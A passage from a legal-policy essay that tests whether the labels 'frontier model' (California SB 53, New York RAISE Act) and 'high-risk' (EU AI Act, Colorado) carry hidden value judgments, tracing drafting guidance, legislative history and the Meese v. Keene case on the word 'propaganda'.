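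SB 53's duties are fairly light, so it can rest on a much weaker premise than a ban on morvs would need. A legislature that doesn't know whether these models are dangerous may still want reports from the people best placed to find out. The premise would then be that *developers of such models know things about serious risks that the public doesn't, and the reports will reveal enough of them to justify the burden of reporting*. This is still a factual claim, but it doesn't require any particular model to be dangerous.

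The California Legislature partly takes this view in its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), where it expects developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Replacing the label with "morv" barely affects this sentence, since the amount of care depends on the risks and not on the label.

Here, a *tesk* means a high-risk AI system under Article 6 of the AI Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness as the example that matters to the leasing trade.

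1. An AI system with a use listed in Annex III and no exemption is a tesk.
2. The provider of a tesk must set up a risk-management system, keep technical documentation and so on.
3. This program evaluates people's creditworthiness, which is a listed use, and no exemption covers it.
4. So its provider must set up a risk-management system, keep technical documentation and so on.

Again the duties survive. "Credit-checking software needs these controls because it's a tesk" does not persuade anyone, and the premise it lacks is this:

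*AI systems with a listed use and no exemption, and those with a safety role in regulated products, pose enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights to warrant the Act's duties.*

This premise combines many claims. It could be true of software that decides who gets a loan and false of some other listed use. Someone who defends the list has to justify each use separately, whereas a single argument about large models might cover everything above California's threshold.

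European legislators did give a reason of this kind in recital 52 of the AI Act, where they justify classing stand-alone systems as high-risk by the severity and probability of the harm that the systems' intended purposes could cause. Anyone who reads the recitals can therefore find the premise, but a recital doesn't have to contain evidence for it. Under the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), which its institutions' legal services wrote for people who draft EU laws, the reasons for a general act need not recount the facts behind it, "much less" assess them. A detailed impact assessment may exist elsewhere, but someone who reads only the Act will find just the assertion.

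The test gives a different result for SB 53's term "catastrophic risk". If a nonsense word replaces it, the definition still refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A definition that describes the harm itself shows why a legislature would care, even without the label. "More than 10^26 operations" and "used to evaluate creditworthiness" describe no harm, so the case for regulation depends more on the label.

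### What official drafters advise

Guideline 14 of the European Union's drafting guide forbids "autonomous normative provisions" in definitions, meaning rules that impose an obligation of their own. The guide's example of poor drafting, from a text on ship safety, defines a "complaint" as information from anyone with an interest in the safety of the ship, unless the member state considers it manifestly unfounded. But the same sentence also forbids anyone to reveal the complainant's identity to the ship's master or owner. The guide recommends moving this secrecy rule to an operative article. Readers may overlook a duty that is not with the others.

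This is a practical version of the ban on creative definitions. The guide adopts it for the sake of readers, without drawing on formal logic.

British drafters have nearly the same rule. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024) gives the bad example of an "information notice" defined as a notice requiring a registered person to send the regulator a return within 30 days. The office would instead write one provision giving the regulator the power to demand information and another requiring the recipient to comply within 30 days. The definition would then only have to identify an information notice as one that the regulator issues under that power.

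The two manuals differ slightly on labels. The European guide lets a definition limit or extend a word's normal meaning, but not contradict it. The British office gives "child", defined as a young person in care, as an example of a misleading label and tells its drafters to avoid it, presumably because anyone who reads "child" later in the act will think of all children. Under the European rule, a drafter might defend the same definition as merely narrowing the word.

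The office also divides definitions into two main kinds. Those with "means" replace the meaning that a term would otherwise have, while those with "includes" or "does not include" adjust it. But the office warns that a term's natural meaning "may influence the way that the definition is interpreted". This warning comes from practising drafters, who have no philosophical theory to defend and have presumably seen courts interpret definitions this way. If they are right, even a definition with "means" doesn't fully replace the old meaning, and Ross was wrong to think that any sound could serve as the defined term.

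So the office tells drafters to be careful with labels that might "colour the meaning in unwanted ways". In the same sentence it asks for a label that gives the reader some clue, and it advises against bland terms such as "the relevant person". "Morv" would go against this advice because it gives no clue at all. "Frontier model" gives a slightly wrong clue, because it suggests a model's rank, which the definition never tests. "High-compute model" would be just as short, would describe the condition that decides whether a model is covered, and would still fit if the compute threshold changed.

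The European label is harder to replace. "Listed-use system" fits Annex III but not the product route, and "Article 6 system" is as bland as "the relevant person". "Regulated-use system" may be the best option, though it isn't a good one. A drafter could also reply that the connotation of "high-risk" is desirable, because it gives judges a reason to keep harmless systems out of the class. The British rule allows this, since it concerns only unwanted connotations.

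Scotland has a stricter standard. The Scottish Government's *Drafting Matters!* reproduces a recommendation from the Scottish Parliament's presiding officer that the text of a bill be "in neutral terms" and contain nothing intended to promote or justify its policy. Under this standard, SB 53's findings would have to be removed, and "high-risk" would at least need a defence. When a parliament keeps the reasons for a policy out of its acts, a loaded label is one of the few places where such a reason can still appear.

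The European guide also suggests a change that would make some labels unnecessary. Some definitions are really rules about scope, such as a directive's definition of "vehicle" as a motor vehicle with at least four wheels and a top speed above 25 km/h. The guide recommends beginning such an act with "This Directive applies to any motor vehicle…" and putting the word "vehicle" in brackets at the end. SB 53 could likewise begin, "This chapter applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations," so that readers would see the conditions before the label.

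### Both definitions clause by clause

The table lists the conditions for a frontier model, as given in Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), beside the parts of Article 6.

| Clause | Does it impose a duty? | Where a value judgment comes in |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: broad data, general output, adaptable to many tasks | No | Hardly anywhere; the conditions describe breadth |
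| SB 53: more than 10^26 operations | No | In the choice of number |
| SB 53: later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count | No; its "shall" only tells people how to count | In the choice to treat a modified model like a new one |
| AI Act, Article 6(1): safety role in a regulated product | No | In older product laws, which decide what needs a third-party check |
| AI Act, Article 6(2): use listed in Annex III | No | In the legislators' choice of uses |
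| AI Act, Article 6(3): exemption | No | In each case, when someone decides whether a risk is "significant" |
| AI Act, Article 6(3): no exemption for profiling | No | In the legislators' decision to rule out such findings for a whole group |
| AI Act, Article 6(4): provider considers a listed system not high-risk | Yes: document the assessment and register | In the decision to keep watch on exempt systems |

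SB 53's definition easily passes the check for hidden duties. Whether it fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" depends on which models are above the threshold. If most of them are among the most advanced, the definition narrows or extends the ordinary meaning, which the European rule would allow. If dozens of mediocre models one day exceed the threshold, the definition will contradict ordinary usage even though its wording hasn't changed.

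Article 6(3) repays a closer look. Besides the test of significant risk, its exemption names four kinds of limited work: a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work that a human has already finished, spotting patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing human review, and preparing for an assessment. Together with the bar on profiling, this gives the following rule for listed uses:

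high-risk if and only if listed, and either profiling or not (harmless and limited).

A program that only converts job applicants' CVs into a single format is a good candidate for the exemption. Its work is procedural, it profiles nobody, and it does no obvious harm.

The formula requires a system to be both harmless and limited in the work it does, but the drafting leaves some room for argument because the exemption applies where a system meets any one of the four conditions. A provider could argue that limited work is enough and that the legislators have already judged such work harmless. A regulator could insist on assessing the risk separately. This matters for the label because, on the provider's reading, nobody has to assess the risk of the individual system. The Commission published draft guidelines on the classification around the same time as the omnibus, according to Paul, Weiss'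 *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, but guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice.

Because of Article 6(4), the law has three groups, although the label suggests only two, regulated and unregulated. The provider of a high-risk system has the full set of duties, the provider of a listed system that claims the exemption must document and register it, and the provider of an unlisted system has to do neither. The Commission's omnibus proposal would have dropped the registration duty, but Parliament and Council restored it, according to the client alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

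Placing these duties in Article 6 doesn't strictly break guideline 14, because Article 6 isn't the Act's definitions article and may contain rules. But the reason for the guideline still applies, because a small company may well stop reading once it learns that its CV converter is not high-risk, and miss the duties in the next paragraph.

The substitution test is also hard to apply to Article 6(4), because the duty falls on a provider who *considers* that the system is not high-risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that words like "say" and "know" complicate rules about replacing terms, and "consider" does the same. A provider may believe that a system isn't high-risk without having a view on whether its task is "narrow" or its risk "significant", so replacing the label with the conditions can change who owes the duty. Read literally, Article 6(4) also imposes nothing on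 a provider who never thought about the question. Regulators are unlikely to accept that reading, but it shows that the duty depends on the provider's opinion about whether the label applies as well as on facts about the system.

### "Risk" and "high-risk"

Article 3 of the AI Act, which lists the Act's definitions, does not define "high-risk AI system". It does define "risk", as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Article 6 classifies systems as high-risk on a different basis, though a reader could reasonably infer from Article 3 that a high-risk system is one for which this combination is high. The European guide's rule that a defined term should keep the same meaning throughout an act supports that inference.

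Annex III doesn't calculate the combination of probability and severity for each system. If a small lender checks 100 applicants a year and a bank checks a million, software that wrongly rejects 2 percent of applicants will wrong two people a year at the lender and 20,000 at the bank. Unless an exemption applies, both systems are high-risk, and both would remain so if the error rate fell to 0.2 percent. The Act doesn't specify whether "probability" refers to each applicant or to the system as a whole. It also has no unit for severity, no formula for combining the two quantities and no level at which the result becomes "high".

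A defender of the Act could fairly answer that legislators can weigh probability and severity for a whole kind of use and then write a list, much as a town sets one speed limit for a road without working out each driver's chance of a crash. Lists are easy to apply, and before a system goes on sale, its provider may have no data on how often it does harm. Article 7 fits this account because it lets the Commission add a use to the list only if the risk is at least as great as that of the systems already there.

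This explains the list but not the label. "High-risk AI system" sounds like a description of the system itself, whereas a speed limit sign reading "50" doesn't describe how dangerous any particular driver is. The comparison in Article 7 also starts from the existing list, so it can't show that the original entries belonged there.

The rule on profiling shows the mismatch clearly. If a provider could prove that its program for profiling job applicants had never harmed anyone and almost certainly never would, the program's risk would be very low under the definition in Article 3, but it would still be a high-risk AI system under Article 6. The legislators may have had excellent reasons for this, such as distrust of providers' own claims about profiling. Even so, the Act allows a system to be high-risk while posing almost no risk, which is odd unless "high-risk" is read as a bare label.

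### Hard cases and other limits

The substitution test works well where the conditions clearly apply or clearly don't. In hard cases, a meaningful label may do more than link facts to duties. Brożek imagines that someone in Ross's tribe kills an animal that is not a totem. The tribe kills this kind of animal only once a year, at a special ceremony, and it supplies all the chief's meat. No rule covers the act, but the elders can reason that it resembles two others that make a person tû-tû, and they will probably order a purification. Brożek argues that legislators did something similar when they adapted the rules of ownership to intellectual property.

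Suppose a company uses 0.7 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.5 × 10^26 to have an older model write the training texts. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications, but it isn't clear whether writing the texts is part of the training run. If it is, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds the act's threshold. If the act said "morv" instead of "frontier model", a judge would have to decide from the counting rule and the act's purpose. With "frontier model" in the text, the judge might also ask whether the model is in fact among the most advanced. The label would then help decide who owes a duty, and it would no longer be quite true that replacing it leaves the duties unchanged. We can't learn from the wording alone how often judges reason this way.

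A check on the text cannot establish the factual premises either, because that takes measurements of models and evidence about the listed uses. Providers may apply Article 6 quite differently from the formula above, or from one another.

Passing these checks doesn't show that a law is good, either. If the AI Act called everything on its list a "regulated-use system", it would do better on every check in the drafting manuals, even if half the uses on the list were harmless.

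## What the drafting history shows about the two labels

A statute shows which label its drafters chose but not why, so a critic has to look for the reasons in earlier versions of the bill, committee papers, lobbyists' letters and veto messages. Earlier versions are good evidence of what changed and roughly when. The stated reasons for a change are weaker evidence of why it was made, because those who voted for it may have had other reasons.

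Drafters in the United States changed the wording around the figure of 10^26 operations but not the figure itself, whereas drafters in the European Union kept the term "high-risk" and changed which systems it covers.

### How "frontier" became a policy term

It isn't clear who coined "frontier AI". Shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Jack Stilgoe, known for his work on responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had invented the term and that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked him for a source and said that the first proper definition he could find was in a research paper (Making Science Public, 2023). *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, dates the phrase to 2018.

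*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, was one of the papers that spread the term. Its definition, which Forrest quotes in *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier*, covers very capable models that might be able to "pose severe risks to public safety", so possible danger was one of the defining conditions.

In the same year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Its definition covered large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, and didn't mention danger. Read literally, that definition excludes every existing model. The British government then built its summit around the term. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* also applied the adjective to companies, calling OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic "frontier AI companies", much as SB 53 later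 did with "frontier developer".

By the end of 2023, "frontier" could mean either "most advanced" or "advanced enough to be dangerous". The two meanings are still hard to separate. For example, Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that "frontier models" refers to highly capable models "that could pose unusually serious risks".

Readers who learned the word "frontier" from Anderljung and colleagues will take it as a warning in SB 53, although the act's definition tests only breadth and training compute. For them, the act offers a fairly good example of a persuasive definition, because it keeps the warning but drops the condition that justified it. The word will suggest only a claim about a model's rank to readers who learned it from the Forum.

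### One number, four labels

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy through President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order used the label "dual-use foundation model", taking "dual-use" from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Its definition mentioned danger, since a model had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

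The number was in a different clause, and the definition of the label didn't depend on it. It began as a stopgap for deciding which models developers had to report until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The order didn't explain why the threshold was 10^26 and not, say, 3 × 10^25.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California legislators had already used its wording in SB 1047, a 2024 bill. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for its members, shows the same phrase about "integer or floating-point operations" and the order's two figures for a large computing cluster: a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Such specific figures are unlikely to match by chance.

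The table follows the figure from one text to the next. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

| Text | Label | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Dangerous capabilities; 10^26 operations as a temporary trigger for reports |
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Covered model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
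| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; or distillation from a frontier model, costing more than $5 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Foundation model, made by a "large developer" | Developer has used more than 10^26 operations on at least one model; the committee added $100 million in revenue |
| SB 53, September 2025 version | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
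| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Frontier model | As in SB 53 |

SB 1047 used the defined term "covered model," which suggests neither danger nor rank. British drafters advise against labels this bland. But the bill's full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and it would have created a Board of Frontier Models, so using a neutral word in the definitions clause evidently doesn't keep a loaded one out of the debate.

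In June 2024, the committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". If no such model was known then, none was known eight months earlier, when Biden signed the order. The threshold was therefore a guess about where the frontier would be later, rather than a description of the models already there.

The bills started with the same threshold but also differed on what it was supposed to track. Under SB 1047, a new state office would have updated the threshold so that it applied to the models that "pose the greatest risk of enabling critical harms". The yearly review in SB 53 is instead supposed to keep the definition in line with the frontier, so the stated target changed from how dangerous a model is to how it ranks against other models.

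Legislators were still considering danger, though. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that compute might not remain the best "proxy for catastrophic risk".

### How "foundation" became "frontier"

The label in SB 53 changed between July and September 2025. In July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), a company became a "large developer" by training one model with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties then covered its foundation models in general, including small ones, although it could explain in its safety protocol why some of them posed no material catastrophic risk.

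The drafters had a practical reason to introduce "frontier model", because the September version limited the duties to models above the threshold and those models needed a name. That reason has nothing to do with making the bill sound more alarming, and the same amendments removed a far more alarming label, "dangerous capability", by merging its definition into that of "catastrophic risk".

Still, the explanation that members received did not match the definition before them. The September analysis told them that frontier models are "the most advanced and capable versions of foundation models" and gave four examples, including R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own account, the base model for R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per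 token:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a thirtieth of the threshold. R1 would have been a frontier model under SB 53 only if its later training had used about 29 times as much compute as the base model did. A member who relied on the committee's examples would almost certainly have been wrong about which models the bill covered. This is only one page of staff analysis, and nobody knows how many members read it, but the ordinary meaning of "frontier" appears alongside the statutory one in the document meant to explain the bill.

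The committee linked the two meanings by writing that progress in AI comes mostly from using more resources, so the models people consider "frontier" at any given time are generally those that took the most compute to train. This wording allows for exceptions, such as R1.

### Who asked for the changes to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he criticised the scope of its definition. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", a criterion close to the European way of classifying AI. His first objection extends the idea of an implied finding, because people may also infer from a label that the models it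 leaves out are safe.

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out its recommendations. The group doubted that compute alone was a good way to decide whom to regulate. In July 2025, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add a second condition, yearly revenue above $100 million, so that the bill would not burden small startups. According to the July analysis, that figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

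By September the revenue threshold was $500 million. The committee listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but it didn't name the opponents who had asked for it. Three of the critics, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, had instead written jointly that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on the developer. Their letter argued against having a revenue threshold, though they may have preferred a high one to a low one if there had to be one.

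Anthropic, which supported the bill, defended the focus on large companies by writing that smaller ones "are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The claim about who is likely to develop powerful models is one of the factual premises that the label leaves unstated. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because, by its own account, it already followed most of the practices the bill required, and competitors would now have to follow them too.

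The power to change the definition also shrank. The July version let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but not to include developers well behind the frontier, even if the attorney general found that they might create substantial catastrophic risk. In that case, the attorney general could only report the problem to the legislature and propose a way to manage it. The drafters clearly understood that a model could be dangerous without being at the frontier, and they chose to treat the two questions separately. The September amendments, again in response to opposition, removed the attorney general's power to change the definition and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations.

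New York's amendments went further. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the version that the state legislature passed in June 2025. Under that version, a model would have qualified as a frontier model if it exceeded 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or if it was distilled from another frontier model at a cost above $5 million. A model distilled from a frontier model for $6 million would therefore have been a frontier model itself, and so would a model distilled from that one for the same amount.

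Applying the label to distilled models stretched the ordinary meaning of "frontier", since a small copy of another developer's model isn't obviously at the frontier. According to Issie Lapowsky's report for the news site Transformer (2025), the sponsors wanted to be sure the act covered companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models by distillation. Distillation can reproduce much of a large model's capability with a fraction of the compute, so the clause extended the label to models that might be equally dangerous.

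Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the entire text with SB 53's. The final result fits their account, since the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the 2025 article and substitutes California's definition, without a minimum computing cost or a distillation clause.

City & State New York (2025) points out that the switch from computing costs to revenue leaves out some companies, because many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors but have little or no income, and companies in China generally have lower revenue. Under the amended act, a company that spends $300 million of its investors' money on a training run and earns nothing is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it owes only the lighter duties.

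The evidence on who wanted these changes is mixed. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes them to pressure from the technology industry. Lapowsky reports that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in the state. But her sources also said that Hochul's rewrite went beyond what the local industry association, Tech:NYC, had asked for, and that the association preferred some of the original wording. Hochul's spokesperson denied that campaign donations affected the governor's decisions.

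In the records from both states, legislators and lobbyists disputed money, powers and scope, including who would have to comply. The word "frontier" remained through every round of amendments in New York, and there is no sign in these records that anyone tried to change it.

### The argument over the word itself

Academics and commentators have objected to the word "frontier" much more strongly than lobbyists have. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because it does harm. Sanders and Schneier make a similar case from American history, in which the idea of a frontier made land seem free for the taking. They write that gold rushes and land grabs gave people a "permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". They fear that the metaphor could do the same for AI companies.

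Sanders and Schneier think the word "frontier" makes reckless development sound heroic. Stilgoe's complaint was almost the reverse. He thought the risks the British government associated with frontier AI were "mostly imaginary" and distracted from people's actual hopes and fears, so the word directed attention to the wrong dangers. Both criticisms could be right about different audiences. But if critics disagree about whether a word glamorises or alarms, a drafter can't easily predict which value judgment it will bring into a law.

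There is a reasonable case for keeping the term "frontier AI." *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends it for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, which are the subject of much current work on AI governance. Few other terms express that idea so briefly. "General-purpose AI" describes what a model can be used for and would include many old or weak models. The post also warns against focusing only on frontier models.

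This defence works better for a policy paper, where "frontier" can refer to different models each year, than for a statute that ties the word to a number. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions, gives the example of US export rules in the 1990s, which set the threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary computers became faster. The review also observes that even an apparently neutral definition picks out one feature of a technology as the most relevant. Replacing "frontier" with "high-compute" would remove the metaphor, but the law would still treat compute as the feature that matters.

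### Six years of "high-risk"

The European Commission's white paper on AI, published in February 2020, already used the phrase "high-risk". It proposed that a system should normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care or transport, and its particular use was likely to create such risks. The white paper gave the example of a program for scheduling hospital appointments. The program meets the first condition, but a fault in the schedule would not normally be serious enough to justify regulation. A few uses, such as recruitment, would count as high-risk in any sector.

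The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act replaced these conditions with the two routes that still exist, through regulated products and through the list in Annex III. A listed use was enough by itself. This made the rule easier to apply but also brought in systems whose particular task was harmless.

Both institutions that had to agree on the text tried to correct this. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to leave out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted listed systems to count only if they posed a significant risk of harm. The exemption in the final Act combines the two ideas by referring to both significant risk and limited kinds of work. It restores part of the white paper's second condition, so a program that only puts CVs into a standard format may now be exempt for much the same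 reason as the hospital schedule would have been in 2020.

The label "high-risk" stayed while its coverage changed, as happens in a persuasive definition, but the direction of the later changes is evidence against manipulation. The 2021 list moved the legal meaning away from the ordinary one, and the exemption moved it back by removing systems that few people would call high-risk. The 2026 omnibus also moved it back by narrowing the meaning of "safety component". Someone who wanted to exploit the warning in "high-risk" would have resisted both the exemption and the narrower meaning.

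### High-risk and trustworthy at once

A different value judgment entered the European text through the word "trustworthy". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) recount in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the white paper called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the use of AI in Europe and identified lack of trust as a main obstacle. The 2021 proposal aimed both to control the risks of AI and to get more people to use it.

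Laux and colleagues argue that the proposal confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal bans practices whose risks are "unacceptable", allows high-risk systems if their remaining risks are "acceptable", and requires a conformity assessment to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". A system therefore becomes officially trustworthy once someone judges its risks acceptable, and for many high-risk systems the company that developed the system can make that judgment.

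Laux and colleagues object that "acceptable" calls for a value judgment, which the proposal leaves mostly to technical experts and developers, although citizens may see the risks quite differently. They also argue that nobody can certify a complex AI system as trustworthy before it goes on sale, because an institution has to earn trust over time through repeated checks and accountability. The idea of acceptable risk was absent from the white paper, but they find it throughout the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019.

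Their article is about the proposal and focuses on public institutions, but the final Act still requires a high-risk system's remaining risk to be acceptable. The Act also requires the system to bear the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European rules. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* describes the mark more favourably, as a shorthand for reliability that depends on oversight by regulators.

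A company buying software to screen job applicants may find that the product is legally classed as high-risk but also carries a mark of conformity. The label sounds like a reason not to buy it, but the mark, which suggests the opposite, is the better guide to what the law permits. Systems considered too dangerous under the Act fall into a separate, prohibited class. "High-risk" therefore means something like "allowed, with precautions", though people who haven't read the Act are unlikely to take it that way.

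### Colorado changes the label

Colorado adopted the European label in Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The bill defined a "high-risk artificial intelligence system" as one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a person's access to things such as education, employment, loans, health care, housing or insurance. Like the European Act, the bill exempted systems that perform "a narrow procedural task".

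The definition classified a system by how much the decision mattered to the person affected, not by how likely the system was to do harm. Once a system had the label, its developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which roughly means unlawful unequal treatment by an AI system. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact and offer people a chance to appeal decisions that went against them.

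Polis signed the act with open reservations. One of his objections was that it regulated discriminatory results whether or not anyone had intended them. The legislature later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and xAI challenged the act in court. In May 2026, SB 26-189 replaced the act. The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk" systems and drops the duty of care.

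By the standards in the drafting manuals, the new label is an improvement, because it describes what the technology does and leaves readers to judge whether that is dangerous. But Colorado also removed the duty of care, which was the heaviest obligation in the old act and the obvious target for businesses. That change alone could explain any fall in opposition, so such a fall would not show that removing a hidden value judgment from the label made the law less controversial.

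Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 percent of Colorado's employers had supported the old act and 60 percent supported the new one. The 20-point difference could come from the lighter duties, the milder name, or both. Separating the two effects would require at least one law that Colorado never had, either a "high-risk" act without the duty of care or an act on "automated decision-making technology" that kept it.

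The two changes may not be independent. A duty to protect people from foreseeable risks has to apply to some class of risky systems, and "high-risk" is a natural name for that class. Once the duty was gone, the drafters had less reason to keep the name.

### "High-impact" as an alternative

Other governments have chosen the term "high-impact". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies it to systems that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as health care, hiring and loan screening. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office uses the same term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that had called such systems "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting".

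Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act also used "high-impact system", but it left the criteria to later regulations, so Parliament debated the label before anyone had set them. The bill died in January 2025. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The terminology of AI regulation* contrasts Canada's harm-based approach with Europe's risk-based one.

"High-impact" seems to suit a list of uses better than "high-risk", because an impact can be large even if harm is unlikely. A program that decides mortgage applications has a large impact on the applicants even if it never makes a mistake. But "high-impact" has connotations too, and South Korea's definition still mentions danger.

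Comparing these laws doesn't show what the choice of word achieved either, because all three impose different duties, and the American memorandum binds federal agencies while the South Korean and European acts bind companies. California's two bills also differ in more than their wording. SB 1047 used the term "covered model" and failed, while SB 53 used "frontier model" and passed. But unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

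The clearest evidence would come from an amendment that changed a label without changing any condition or duty. Legislatures have little reason to pass one. Companies lobby over duties and thresholds because those cost them money, and the label usually changes only when other parts of the law do.

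## Court cases on loaded words with neutral definitions

Few lawsuits are only about a statute's label, but two American cases nearly are. In one, a politician objected to a statute's name for certain films, and the Supreme Court treated the statute's definition and duties as outside the case. In the other, companies were willing to report the facts but refused to describe them with the statute's phrase. The politician lost and the companies won, mostly because the law made the companies use the phrase about themselves.

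### Barry Keene and three Canadian films

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who work for foreign governments in the United States to register with the federal government. In 1942 Congress added rules for "political propaganda". An agent who distributed any had to send the Justice Department a copy and attach a notice naming the foreign government behind it. The definition covered almost any communication intended or suited to influence the American public about a foreign country's policies or about American foreign policy, so a perfectly accurate documentary could qualify. The films that agents reported under the act included *Berlin Means Business and More* and *What is Japan Doing About Energy?*

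In 1983 the department told the National Film Board of Canada that three of its films, two on acid rain and one on nuclear war, were political propaganda. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show the films without becoming known as someone who spread foreign propaganda, so he sued. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Meese v. Keene* (1987).

The act imposed no duties on Keene. The notice on the films didn't contain the word "propaganda", and he could remove the notice before showing them. He objected to the word in the statute because he expected political opponents to use it against him.

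A federal district judge agreed with Keene. The government appealed, and the U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Jurisdictional Statement* that the law would plainly have been valid if Congress had written out the definition wherever the phrase appeared. This argument uses the substitution test as a defence, and it is right that the substitution would leave the legal duties unchanged. But it would change what voters think of a senator who shows such films, which was Keene's complaint.

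### What the Gallup survey measured

Keene's main evidence was a Gallup survey from July 1984. Interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of adults and asked how five disclosures about a state legislative candidate would affect their vote. One was that the candidate had arranged to show the public three foreign films that the Justice Department had classified as "Political Propaganda", and 49.1 percent said this would make them less inclined to vote for the candidate. The sampling error was under four percentage points, so the true share was probably between 45 and 53 percent.

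We can't tell from the survey how much of this reaction was due to the word "propaganda". The question also mentioned that the films were foreign and that the Justice Department had classified them, and either fact might put voters off. A second group should have heard the same question with a neutral label, such as "political advocacy". If, hypothetically, 44 percent of that group had turned against the candidate, the word would account for only about five points. Gallup's question also left out the statutory definition, so we can't tell whether knowing it would have reassured anyone.

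Leonard Doob, a Yale psychologist and expert on propaganda, did compare the two labels, but he relied only on his professional judgment. He declared that "political propaganda" stigmatises the people who distribute the material in a way that "political advocacy" would not. The government offered no evidence to rebut him or the survey.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Appellants* supports its position with a prediction from *Block v. Meese*, a 1986 appeals court decision about the same law. The court predicted that if officials regularly called the same films "advocacy", the word "would soon produce the same degree of skepticism". This prediction and Doob's could both be right if the new label helped at first and the benefit later wore off. A survey with two wordings could test Doob's prediction in a week, but testing the court's would take years.

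### The ruling and the dissent

The Supreme Court ruled against Keene by five votes to three. It accepted his evidence that showing the films could damage his reputation and his chances of re-election, which gave him the right to sue. *Keene* therefore holds that the word's negative connotations didn't violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech in these circumstances, not that a neutral definition removes those connotations.

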